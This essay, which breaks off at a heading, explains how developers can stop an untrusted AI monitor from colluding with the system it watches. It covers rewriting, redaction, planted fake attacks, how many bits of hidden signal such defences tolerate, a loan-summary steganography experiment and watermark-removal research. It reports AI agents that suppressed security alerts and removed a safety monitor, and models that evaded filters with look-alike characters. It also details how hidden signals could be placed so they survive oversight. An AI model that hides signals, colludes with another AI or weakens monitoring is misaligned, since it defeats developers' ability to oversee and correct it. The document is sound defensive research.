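# Preventing collusion between an AI system and its AI monitor when the actions are not text

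## A monitor that may side with the system it watches

AI monitoring means using one AI system to check what another does. The system being checked, called the *policy*, might write a program, edit a photograph or move a robot arm. The *monitor* examines each action and either lets it pass or raises an alarm. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect and can block it, while others review the records afterwards. AI companies already use monitors on their in-house agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision), because those agents produce far more work than people could read.

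OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how strong a monitor should be. In March 2026 OpenAI was using one of its most powerful models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as its monitor. Anthropic uses monitors that are weaker than the models they watch, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) describes the trade-off behind this disagreement. A weaker monitor that the developer trusts cannot evaluate everything a stronger policy does, but a monitor strong enough to do so might collude with the policy.

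A monitor is *trusted* if its developer has good grounds for ruling out that it would let bad actions through on purpose, and *untrusted* if not. An untrusted monitor may still be honest. Being weaker than the system it watches is not enough to make a monitor trusted. In April 2026 Anthropic was using such a weaker monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, to watch Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same family. An untrusted monitor may still be worth accepting because it may be the only one able to judge the work. A monitor that cannot follow a piece of work can only approve it or flag it as unintelligible, and a developer who gets thousands of such flags a day will soon stop reading them.

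Researchers have proposed three measures to stop an untrusted monitor from colluding with the system it watches: rewriting what the monitor sees, withholding parts of it, and mixing in fake attacks. They developed these measures for text and code written by language models. AI systems also act through images, speech, movement and internal signals, and it is far from obvious that the measures work there too.

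### What counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In the narrower sense that applies to a policy and its monitor, the monitor colludes when it passes a bad action on purpose because it recognises the policy as a partner.

Many bad actions get past monitors without any collusion. The policy and the monitor may have learned from the same data and so have the same blind spot, in which case the monitor misses exactly the faults that the policy tends to make. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) identifies this as the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI systems: shared training data or similar architectures can produce correlated behavior that looks like coordination. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because rewriting the monitor's input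 to remove secret signals doesn't help if the monitor cannot recognize the fault.

A monitor can also be lenient toward actions it produced itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness, and varied where the action appeared in the conversation and who had produced it. The models judged an action safer or more correct when it appeared in their own part of the conversation, especially when they had actually just produced it. In a test with patches (small changes to a program), the chance that a working patch got a better rating than a failing one fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same turn it wrote it. Merely telling a model that the work was its own had little effect.

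Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that this leniency has the same causes as collusion, though the outcome is similar. Showing the action to the monitor in a fresh conversation removes much of the leniency, but would do nothing about a monitor that passes bad actions deliberately. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively no preference for their own outputs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one. The models in that test were told that they were grading their own work, a condition in which Khullar and colleagues found little bias, so the result is weak evidence about leniency and weaker evidence about collusion.

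### What collusion requires

The collusion that earlier researchers feared, as Khullar and colleagues describe it, is a monitor's failure to report an action that it infers to come from a copy of itself and not from a test. The description already contains two requirements, and there is one more underneath them:

1. The monitor has a motive to let the policy's bad actions through.
2. The monitor has a way to recognise the policy as its partner.
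3. The monitor believes that the case in front of it is real.

The evidence on whether a monitor would have a motive to side with the system it watches is thin and points both ways. In October 2026 two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks. One suppressed security alerts, and the other removed a safety monitor from code it was copying. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. A general tendency to avoid oversight would be one source of such a motive, though these incidents were not collusion, because neither agent was a monitor overlooking the actions of a system it watched.

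Anthropic, however, calls collusion between its models unlikely in an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored, a substantial minority of them picked by random sampling, text searches and other methods that don't depend on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Such reading would expose a monitor that often covers for its partner, but the sample would probably contain no trace of one that did so once in a hundred thousand cases, when something important was at stake. None of the three measures addresses a monitor's motive to collude; they are for a developer who has to assume that the motive might exist.

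For the monitor to recognize the policy, something must pass from the policy to the monitor. A *carrier* is anything that reaches the monitor and could hold a message, such as text, pixels, sound, movement, the timing of events, or a model's internal states. A *hidden signal* is a pattern in the carrier that a partner can read and others either do not notice or cannot read. If reading it takes knowledge that the sender and receiver have and the overseer lacks, that knowledge is a *shared key*. People have to agree on a key beforehand, but two copies of one model might not need to, because each would be likely to look for whatever pattern the other would pick. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the general point that AI agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication.

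In many deployments, one policy does all the work, and the monitor may well have identified which model it is with hardly any need for a signal. But the monitor cannot assume that a given item came from that policy, because the developer may have made it up. In practice, then, a sign that the policy produced the item serves mainly as evidence that the item is real.

### Which measure attacks what

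Two measures aim to prevent recognition. *Re-encoding* produces the carrier again with the same function but different incidental detail. For text this is paraphrasing, in which another model restates the policy's report in its own words and so removes any signal that lay in the original choice of words. *Redaction* withholds the parts of the carrier that the monitor does not need for its judgement. A monitor that checks whether a program is safe to run can perhaps do without the program's comments, variable names and arrival time. Someone has to decide what to withhold, though, and withholding the wrong part leaves an honest monitor without evidence it needs.

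*Planted attacks* are fake bad actions that the developer mixes in with the policy's real actions to weaken the monitor's belief that a case is real. If the monitor approves a planted attack, the developer learns that it failed the test. A monitor that knows about the practice also has to consider that any bad action it sees may be a test, which gives even a disloyal monitor a reason to report it. The deterrent works only as long as the monitor can't identify the fakes. Any feature that reveals an item as fake is called a *tell*.

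Researchers often call planted attacks honeypots, but they also use that word for *staged situations*. A staged situation is a fake opportunity to misbehave that the developer shows to the policy, such as an unlocked account, a file of passwords, or a supervisor who seems to have gone home. It tests whether the policy misbehaves, whereas a planted attack tests whether the monitor reports what looks like misbehavior by the policy. A staged situation also has to respond believably to whatever the policy does next, perhaps for hours, while a planted attack is a record of something already over and only has to be believable when the monitor reads it.

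Anthropic's April report discusses at length whether a model under study might recognise the test scenarios built for it. Separately, it describes small experiments in which a model acted as monitor and might have been tempted to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. The experiments found nothing concerning, but the samples were small and a model had written the scenarios. Anthropic itself thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic, and a monitor that recognised one as a test would have behaved well whatever its leanings. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so the result depends largely on one Claude model's judgement of another.

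### How much signal the defence can bear

Re-encoding usually doesn't have to remove a signal completely, because planted attacks make a faint signal useless for collusion.

Suppose that planted attacks make up 99 of every 100 apparent attacks that a monitor sees, and that nothing tells them apart from the real one. The monitor should then give any apparent attack a 1% chance of being real. Now suppose that the policy marks its real attacks with a signal of *k* bits, that is, with a pattern of *k* yes-or-no choices that the shared key fixes in advance. The developer doesn't know the key, so a planted attack shows the right pattern only by luck, with probability 2^−k. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the pattern are the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier the pattern is in a real attack than in a planted one:

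odds that the item is real = (1/99) × (1 / 2^−k) = 2^k / 99

The odds are even when 2^k = 99, which gives k = log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits.

| Bits of signal that reach the monitor | Chance that an item with the right pattern is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6.6 | 50% |
| 8 | 72% |
| 10 | 91% |

In this example, the defence holds roughly as long as fewer than 6.6 bits survive. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, a survey of ways to hide messages, mention pairs of synonyms such as "can" and "is able" as a place to put a bit. Seven places in a document where either synonym would do can hold seven bits, which is already over that threshold. A photograph has millions of pixels, so it offers many more places to hide bits.

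Even odds are the right threshold only if the monitor would lose as much by passing a planted attack as it would gain by passing a real one. Call the loss C and the gain B, both measured by the monitor's own values. The monitor expects to gain from passing an apparent attack once the odds that it is real exceed C/B, so the threshold becomes log₂ 99 + log₂(C/B) bits. If the loss is ten times the gain, the defence can tolerate about 10 bits of signal. If the gain is more than 99 times the loss, the threshold drops below zero and the monitor will pass apparent attacks with no signal at all. Deterrence then fails, but the test still works, because a monitor that passes everything will almost certainly pass a planted attack first and give itself away.

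Planting more fake attacks also helps, but slowly. Each doubling of their number offsets one bit of signal, so offsetting ten more bits takes about a thousand times as many fakes. Removing those bits from the signal is usually the better option. Planted attacks also protect less if the monitor can recognise them as fake. If it can spot 98 of the 99 planted attacks, only one fake and one real attack are left, and it has even odds of picking the real one without receiving any signal. Recognisable fakes are therefore as serious a problem as signals that can get through.

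The figure of 2^−k depends on the developer not knowing the key. A developer who obtained an attack containing the genuine pattern could copy the pattern into planted attacks, and it would no longer distinguish real attacks from planted ones. The developer might obtain such an attack if the policy attacks in a staged situation.

### The prisoners' problem

A signal that shifts these odds carries almost no message. It only has to show that the item is genuine, which cryptographers call authentication. The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons connected authentication with hidden messages in 1983. He described two accomplices in separate cells who can communicate only through letters that the warden's people carry. The warden allows the letters on condition that he can read them all, and he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forged or altered message. The prisoners expect this, so their letters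 must look innocent, hide an escape plan and prove who wrote them.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons's prison story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for instance, how many missiles there were but not where they were. Each side had to make sure that the other's equipment did not secretly send anything else.

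With an untrusted monitor, the policy is the prisoner who writes, the monitor is the prisoner who reads, and the developer is the warden. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) apply the problem to language models in a similar way, with a sender, a receiver and an auditor. They add an *outsider*, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know how the sender encodes things. If the receiver can use something in a message that the outsider cannot extract, that suggests the message has hidden content. Unlike the warden, who could stop the letters and lose nothing, the developer wants the monitor's honest opinion of what the policy sends.

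A passive warden reads the traffic and reports what looks suspicious, while an active warden changes it. Wartime postal censors were active wardens. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the censors deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change had kept the meaning, but the exact wording evidently mattered more to the recipient.

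Forgery also has a precedent. In 1586 the English secret police broke the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots and added a postscript to one of her letters, asking for the names of the six gentlemen who were to kill Queen Elizabeth. This was how they learned who the men were. The postscript was convincing because the forgers could write it in Mary's cipher.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can block hidden signals completely only if his model of the communication is as good as the prisoners' own and the content separates cleanly from the redundant detail around it. He can then replace that detail with noise. If content and detail are intertwined, he can only reduce how much hidden information survives his rewriting. That may be enough for a developer who also plants attacks, provided the amount that survives is below the threshold.

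### Judging one thing and executing another

In the prison, the warden delivers the altered letter. An AI developer can instead rewrite only the monitor's copy and leave the action itself unchanged. Clumsy rewriting then can't break anything the policy made, but the monitor no longer judges the action that the developer executes. Suppose the policy writes a program, a second model rewrites it, the monitor judges the rewritten version, and the computer runs the original. If the rewriting happened to remove a harmful line, even an honest monitor approves the program without ever seeing that line. If the rewriting introduced a fault, the monitor raises an alarm about a fault that the original doesn't have. The monitor's verdict is therefore only as reliable as the match between copy and original in whatever respect makes the action dangerous.

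The developer can close this gap by executing the rewritten version. Network engineers did the same with active wardens. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a system that routes all traffic through wardens, which alter it to remove the slack where a covert communication could hide while keeping the open communication working. The drawback is that the rewriting must preserve the action's function. A robot's altered movement must still put the cup on the table, and an altered program must still compute the right payroll.

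How much alteration an action can tolerate depends on the kind of action. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk and colleagues (2003) call the tolerable level Minimal Requisite Fidelity, a signal quality that is good enough for users but ruins a covert message. They contrast structured carriers, such as internet protocols, with unstructured ones, such as images. Random noise would break a protocol, but its specification fixes what each part means, so a warden who follows it knows exactly what he can change. Fisk and colleagues conclude that he can completely eliminate certain hidden channels this way. Images have no such specification, so a warden can safely add noise only up to the point where people begin to notice.

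That limit is a problem when a machine reads the hidden signal, because a model may detect differences between pixels that no person can see. A picture that still looks right to people may therefore hold the signal. In the warden's favour, Anderson and Petitcolas point out that the warden can also add any noise that the sender can add without spoiling the picture.

If an untrusted model does the rewriting, it might carry the signal over into the new version. A trusted model is likely to be weaker than the policy and may damage work it does not understand. The developer chose an untrusted monitor because of this same limitation in trusted models.

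Whether the measures work for images, speech, movement or other non-text outputs therefore has to be established case by case. It depends on whether anyone can re-encode the output without losing its function, whether anyone knows which parts the monitor can do without, and whether anyone can make fakes good enough to convince a capable monitor.

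## Loan summaries: what rewriting removes from text

Text should be the easiest carrier to re-encode, since any competent language model can paraphrase it. Anwar and colleagues tested how much of a hidden signal survives paraphrasing, using summaries of loan applications. A model summarises an application, and a reader then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. The correct answer is always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones, but the summary is not allowed to mention nationality. An applicant's finances point to the correct answer only about 70% of the time, so a reader that scores well above that must have learned the nationality some other way.

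To create the signal, the researchers asked the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to mark its summaries according to a rule, such as using capital letters in the headings for English applicants and lower case for Welsh ones. They then deleted the rule and trained the model further on the results. It learned both to write marked summaries and to read the marks. Writing and reading ran separately, so only the summary passed between them.

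In this experiment, the writer stands in for a policy and the reader for a monitor that shares the policy's key. Neither had any reason to collude, and there was no bad action for the reader to overlook. The experiment directly shows whether a signal gets through, but we can only infer that a colluding monitor could use it.

### Three places to put a mark

Anwar and colleagues sort hidden signals in text by where they appear. A *structural* signal is in the formatting, such as the case of a heading, an extra space, or a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin one it resembles. A *syntactic* signal is in the choice between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "big" and "large". A *semantic* signal is in the meaning, that is, which facts the writer includes and whether it presents them as good or bad news.

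Models sometimes develop such signals without anyone teaching them. Skaf and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, rewarded a small model for solving problems while a filter looked for forbidden characters and words. The model switched to look-alike characters and synonyms. This loan experiment derives from an earlier one by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model learned to convey nationality through the general slant of its summaries.

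The new experiment used two marks of each class. For the first semantic mark, the writer gave Welsh applicants a suspicious memo that criticized them for missing information, such as a credit history or collateral, which had never been part of the application. For the second, the writer interpreted the same fact in opposite ways, so that a master's degree was a sign of analytical ability in an English applicant and of possible overqualification in a Welsh one.

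The original model, without the fine-tuning, then rewrote 1,000 new summaries for each mark. The researchers ran three random seeds per mark and tried two sets of instructions. The mild set, adapted from one that Anthropic had used on mathematical reasoning, required the rewriter to keep the structure and every detail. The aggressive set listed places where a signal might be hidden, from first letters to punctuation, and called for new vocabulary, new sentence boundaries and, where the meaning allowed, a new order.

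| Mark (English / Welsh) | Class | Reader's accuracy before | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting | Summaries damaged by aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / lower case | Structural | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 12% |
| Numbered list / dashes | Structural | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 12% |
| "Employment" / "job" | Syntactic | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 24% |
| Active / passive voice | Syntactic | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 16% |
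| Neutral summary / suspicious memo | Semantic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Facts in a good / bad light | Semantic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14% |

The mild rewriter removed one of the six marks, grammatical voice. It changed rather little of the text. Depending on the mark, its versions shared 46 to 74% of their adjacent word pairs with the original. It also did not follow some of its instructions. The instructions called for numbered lists and ruled out bullet points, which should have removed the list mark, yet the reader still got 96% of those summaries right. In one of the published examples, the rewriter kept the dashes.

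### Reading the scores

If rewriting erases the mark, a reader that relies only on the mark would have to guess, scoring 0.50 when English and Welsh applicants are equal in number. A reader that can also use the finances would score about 0.70. The score of 0.50 for grammatical voice suggests that the readers had not learned to use the finances, which is plausible because the mark always gave the answer in training.

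If so, the score of 0.74 for list format means that about half of those marks stayed legible, since a reader that can read the mark in 48% of the summaries and guesses on the rest scores 0.74. But the researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each mark, so the list reader may have picked up something about finances. In that case, its 0.74 is barely more than the finances alone would give.

The 0.38 accuracy for "employment" and "job" is more surprising. A reader guessing at random on 1,000 summaries would nearly always score within about 0.03 of 0.50, so this reader was systematically wrong. One of the published rewrites suggests why. The original summary describes an English applicant and uses "employment", the word that marks applicants as English. The aggressive rewriter, instructed to choose its own vocabulary, avoided that word and wrote "a decade of experience in their present job",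 which replaced the English mark with the Welsh one. If this happened often, the rewriter was partly reversing the signal, and a partner that knew about the rewriter could reverse its own answers and be right 62% of the time.

How much use is a partly legible mark? If a reader gets a yes-or-no mark right with probability *p*, and errs equally often in both directions, each summary gives it

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

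That comes to 0.17 bits for an accuracy of 0.74, and about 0.04 bits for either 0.61 or 0.38. For structural and syntactic marks, then, the aggressive rewriter achieved most of what a developer needs, even where it didn't erase the mark completely. The suspicious memo still carries 0.71 bits, at an accuracy of 0.95, and the slanted facts carry the full bit.

With 99 fakes for every real attack, one bit is far below the 6.6-bit threshold and raises the chance that an item is real only from 1% to 2%. The writer sent only one bit per summary because it slanted all its remarks about an applicant the same way. A policy that slanted seven facts independently, each up or down according to the key, could send seven bits in one summary if its partner had learned to read them.

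All these scores come from readers trained on untouched summaries. A partner trained on rewritten ones might find traces that these readers missed, so even the 0.50 for grammatical voice does not prove that rewriting removed every trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) raises the same problem for training, where a model that learns with a rewriter in place may learn signals that survive the rewriting. The roadmap cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models, trained explicitly against a rewriter, still communicated. It suggests training with one rewriter and deploying a very different one, in the hope that a code fitted to the first fails on the second.

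Anwar and colleagues note, however, that they planted their marks deliberately, and that marks emerging by themselves in training may be noisier and easier to destroy. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the best codes they could build to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a signal could still reach 6.6 bits in 2.2 kilobytes, or roughly 350 words, and a policy's report on a day's programming can easily be longer.

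### The price of aggressive rewriting

The aggressive rewriter damaged 16% of the summaries overall, and between 12 and 24% depending on the mark. The mild one damaged 3%. Some of the errors would matter to any lender. Annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, twelve years in a role became "a decade and a half", and exact figures for income and spending became a remark that costs surpassed earnings.

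The percentages are rough because they are based on 100 pairs of texts per mark, and the judge was the same base model that did the rewriting. The judge could also be strict. It failed one rewrite that kept every figure but spelled out the dollar amounts in words.

In a second check, which didn't depend on that judge, the researchers gave 2,000 unmarked summaries, before and after rewriting, to a model that had learned to decide on such summaries. Its overall accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.66 under the aggressive rewriter. Its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.74 on applicants it should accept, but fell from 0.67 to 0.59 on those it should reject. The rewriter had replaced alarming numbers with vague phrases, and the model became more lenient.

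This may be the most worrying number in the experiment for a developer. If rewriters tend to blur specific details, and warning signs tend to be specific, an honest monitor that reads aggressive rewrites could become more lenient in the same way. A developer who used rewriting to prevent collusion would then also have weakened honest monitoring.

### When the meaning is the mark

Better rewriting cannot remove semantic marks as long as the rewriter has to keep the meaning. If the reader's verdict depends only on a summary's meaning, and the rewriter keeps all of that meaning, the reader will give the same verdict after rewriting, however different the words are. In the summaries with slanted facts, 83% of the word pairs were new after aggressive rewriting, and the reader still made no mistakes.

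The slanted summaries carried their mark in their tone, and the aggressive instructions required the rewriter to preserve tone and intent along with the facts, so the experiment made the mark more likely to survive than it had to be. A rewriter told to drop every assessment could have cut the remark about overqualification without changing any figures, though that would be redaction rather than just re-encoding. The suspicious memo is harder to handle because its complaint about missing collateral reads like a statement of fact, and a rewriter that sees only the summary can't know that the application never covered collateral.

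### Reducing the summary to a form

Redaction can go much further than cutting a few adjectives. Suppose the monitor never sees the summary, only a form with a fixed set of fields and a fixed list of permitted values for each. If the first field has *v*₁ permitted values, the second *v*₂ and so on, there are *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ ways to fill in the form. No code can distinguish more messages than that, so the form carries at most

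log₂ *v*₁ + log₂ *v*₂ + … + log₂ *v*ₙ bits.

This limit applies to semantic signals as much as to any others, and the developer doesn't need to know the key or even suspect that there is one. A form built from details that appear in the loan summaries might look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | full-time, part-time, self-employed | 1.58 |
| Education | high school, vocational school, bachelor's, master's | 2 |
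| Years in current role | 0–2, 3–5, 6–10, more than 10 | 2 |
| Income exceeds expenses | yes, no | 1 |
| Loan as a share of annual income | under 25%, 25–50%, 51–100%, over 100% | 2 |
| Whole form | 384 combinations | 8.58 |

Even this short form can carry more than the limit of 6.6 bits. Removing the education field leaves 96 combinations, or 6.58 bits, which is just under the limit. The form can't include exact dollar amounts, because the last three digits of a single amount can hold almost 10 bits. A blank counts as one more permitted value. Bits also add up across forms, so the monitor should judge each form without memory of the others.

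The policy will seldom be able to use all of that capacity. If it fills in the form itself, someone can check its entries against the application, and if a simple program copies the values across, the policy can't alter them at all. But it can still choose when to misbehave. The partners might agree that it will do so only when the applicant is a part-time worker with a master's degree, more than ten years in the role and a small loan. Every entry would be true, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. Anwar and colleagues mention this family of techniques, in which the sender selects a carrier that already has the right features and alters nothing.

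Planted fake attacks can limit this trick, but only if the developer spreads them evenly over the combinations. With 96 combinations and 99 fakes for every real attack, the agreed combination appears in about one fake for each real attack, so the monitor has at best even odds of picking the real one. If the developer builds the fakes from typical applications, a rare combination may almost never appear among them, and the monitor could identify the real attack from that combination almost alone. The bound in bits gives the number of combinations that the fakes have to cover.

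In the loan task, the monitor loses little by seeing only the form. Checking whether income exceeds expenses gives about 70% accuracy, which is the most that the financial data allows. But one applicant in the synthetic data is 22 years old, has a master's degree and has worked for 12 years in the same role. Anyone who reads that summary should notice that the applicant would have started a business at age ten. The form has no field for age, so the monitor would see only a well-educated applicant with long experience. Adding age in four bands would expose the contradiction and add two bits to the form.

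The form can also hide misconduct that the monitor is meant to find. A policy that writes hostile summaries of Welsh applicants is treating them unfairly, whether or not the hostility is also a signal, and a monitor that sees only the fields can't detect it. The lender could fix this by using only the form to make its decisions too, since hostile prose that nobody reads does no harm. That works when a decision depends on a few known criteria, but in a computer program the danger might be in any line, and no one can list in advance the fields that would reveal it.

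### Rewriting as a test for hidden reasoning

Anthropic has also used rewriting to find out whether a model hides reasoning in the text it writes before answering. A model might, for instance, choose a numbered list over a bulleted one to store one bit of information it needs later. Rewriting the reasoning while the model works, to see whether its answers get worse, is the obvious test, but it distracts the model. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asking a model to break its thoughts into blocks, without rewriting them, cut its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 7%.

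The company therefore trains two copies of a model and compares them. In the first test, in 2025, it collected 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite them. It trained one copy of the base model (the model as it was before reinforcement learning) on the originals and another on the rewrites. The second copy should have done worse if the exact wording had carried useful hidden content, but the two scored almost the same.

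Anthropic repeated the test in 2026 with 11,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, and again with 9,000 from Claude Mythos Preview. The copies performed very similarly both times. The company concluded that people can probably understand most of the information in the reasoning that these models use on mathematical tasks. The transcripts came from versions before the final ones because the test is expensive. Anthropic expected the final models to give similar results.

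Anwar and colleagues object that either outcome has an innocent and a worrying explanation. The two copies may score alike because there was no hidden content, or because it survived the rewriting and reached both. When the second copy scores worse, the rewriter may have destroyed hidden content or damaged the ordinary reasoning. Both problems appeared with their six marks, as the mild rewriter left five readable and the aggressive one harmed the content. They add that a base model might fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples, so the copies would score alike even though the original model relied on the code.

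The objection shows that the test can miss hidden content, but not that it did. The loan experiment used a fairly small open model as the rewriter, while Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 in 2026, with new instructions that made it copy fewer long passages. Mathematical reasoning also gives a writer less room to vary the meaning than a character sketch of a loan applicant does, as the critics acknowledge.

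The more the rewriter removes, the more the test can rule out. In the online discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, someone who appears to be the author guesses that rewriting broke at least a fifth of any link between form and content. Hidden reasoning could then account for at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy, whereas removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. This estimate is reasonable for signals in formatting and word choice. But rewriting may remove none of a signal in the meaning, in which case the measured gap sets no limit on hidden reasoning. According to the same reply thread, paraphrasing would not remove "semantic encoded reasoning", though the guess there is that current models do little of it.

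Newer models may be harder to test this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and more jargon-heavy than before, which gives a rewriter more chances to misread and garble it. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, and a model would need much the same skill to place a deliberate mark.

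A more basic limitation for collusion is that the test detects hidden content only if that content helps a model solve mathematical problems. A few bits that signal "this one is real" to a monitor would not help, so the two copies would score the same with or without them.

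## How much rewriting makes a text lose its origin

In the loan experiment, some marks were still readable after one aggressive rewrite. A developer could rewrite the result repeatedly, hoping that every mark eventually disappears. Researchers have studied repeated rewriting mainly for watermarks, the hidden signals that AI companies put into their models' output to recognise it later.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how a text watermark usually works. When the model has several acceptable next words, it slightly favours those selected by a secret key. A detector with the same key counts the favoured words, and a long passage with unusually many of them probably came from the model. Google has watermarked Gemini's text this way since 2024, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for future Claude models.

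A developer who rewrites a policy's report is in the same position as someone who tries to remove a watermark without the key, and the colluding monitor corresponds to the detector. But these watermarks mostly affect word choice, while a policy could also put its mark in the meaning.

### The random-walk theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark withstands enough rewriting if certain conditions hold. Researchers still cite the result as a "proven ceiling" on robustness, as in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026). The proof imagines an attacker who changes a text in small random steps and takes back every step that makes it worse. The attacker needs:

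1. A way to make small changes, such as replacing a few words. Many changes may spoil the text, but the chance that a change keeps the quality must never fall below some fixed number, ε_pert.
2. A quality checker, which gives any answer to a prompt a score from 0 to 1. The attacker keeps a change only if the new text scores at least as well as the original.
3. A walk that reaches every acceptable text. Some chain of accepted changes must lead from any good text to any other, and the walk must not be tied to a fixed rhythm, such as returning to a text only after an even number of steps.

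Under these conditions, the starting text gradually stops affecting where the walk is. The chance of finding the walk at any particular text settles at a fixed value, which depends on the kind of changes and on the checker. Neither depends on the key, so the final text doesn't either. The detector therefore flags the final text no more often than it flags unmarked text. If its false alarm rate is ε_pos, the attacker escapes detection with a probability of about 1 − ε_pos. The basic version of the theorem guarantees only half of that, because it requires the third condition only for texts of at least median quality.

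After a complete walk, a real attack is therefore no more likely than a planted one to show the partners' pattern, so the monitor cannot use the pattern to distinguish them.

### Mixing time

One shuffle of a deck of cards leaves long runs in their old order, and a player who remembers that order has an advantage. After enough shuffles, the advantage is gone. The *mixing time* of a random walk is the number of steps after which the probability of any outcome is within a small number ε of what it would be if the starting point had no effect.

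Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, give the standard bound:

mixing time ≤ constant × 1/(1 − *g*) × log(1/(π_min × ε))

Here π_min is the long-run probability of the rarest acceptable text, and *g* is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of step probabilities. Roughly, *g* is the fraction of the slowest-fading trace of the starting text that survives each step. At *g* = 0.99 that trace halves about every 69 steps, and at *g* = 0.9999 about every 6,900. The number of acceptable texts may be enormous, but it enters the formula only through a logarithm, so whether the attack is practical depends mostly on *g*. Nobody can compute *g* for real text, because the table would need a row for every possible text.

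As a simplified case, suppose a report has 200 places where either of two synonyms would do, and each step picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose the word. Redrawing every place at least once takes about 1,180 steps on average. A developer who also plants 99 fake attacks for every real one can stop after about 680 steps. By then, about 6.6 places on average have not been redrawn, so at most about 6.6 bits of a mark survive on average, which is the limit of what this many fakes can offset. Real text needs more steps, because words depend on their neighbours and the checker has to reject many replacements.

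### Tests of the theorem's conditions

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tried their attack on 200-token news passages written by Llama 2 (a token is a word or part of one). A smaller model refilled short gaps in the text, while other models checked the quality. The detector's score is the number of standard deviations a text lies above the average for unmarked text. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a score of *z* can supply at most *z*²/(2 ln 2) bits of evidence that the mark is present, which can be compared with the 6.6-bit limit.

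| Watermark | Average score before | Average score after | Bits at that score, before | Bits at that score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW (new list of favoured words at each position) | 6.2 | 1.6 | 28 | 1.9 |
| Unigram (one fixed list) | 8.2 | 1.5 | 49 | 1.5 |
| EXP (leaves the odds of each word unchanged on average) | 3.5 | 0.7 | 9 | 0.4 |

Evidence this weak would do little to help a monitor that also faces planted attacks. GPT-4 rated the rewritten passages only slightly worse than the originals, but no humans rated them.

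Harel-Canada and colleagues first collected human verdicts on 795 edits and compared automatic checkers with them. The best checker, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. The F1 score drops both when a checker approves bad edits and when it rejects good ones. This checker was too expensive to use over a long series of edits, so the attacks used one that scored 69.8%. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers expected that better ones might make the attack workable.

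With that checker, the walks removed the watermark in 26.1% of attempts on average. Human reviewers then found that most of the successful texts had become worse, which lowered the rate to 10.5%. The rate varied widely with the watermark and the rewriting method. Rewriting sentence by sentence removed the SIR watermark in 75% of attempts, or 49% after the review. Replacing single words never removed the Adaptive watermark.

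These rates are probably too pessimistic for a developer who plants fake attacks. The researchers counted a watermark as removed only if the score ended less than two standard deviations above the unmarked average, which leaves at most 2.9 bits by the formula above. With 99 fakes per real attack, the developer could still tolerate a score of three standard deviations, or 6.5 bits. The reviewers also judged fluency and style, which hardly matter in a copy that only the monitor reads. But their instructions did not ask whether the facts were still right, which matters a great deal for monitoring.

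### A recognisable origin may carry no signal

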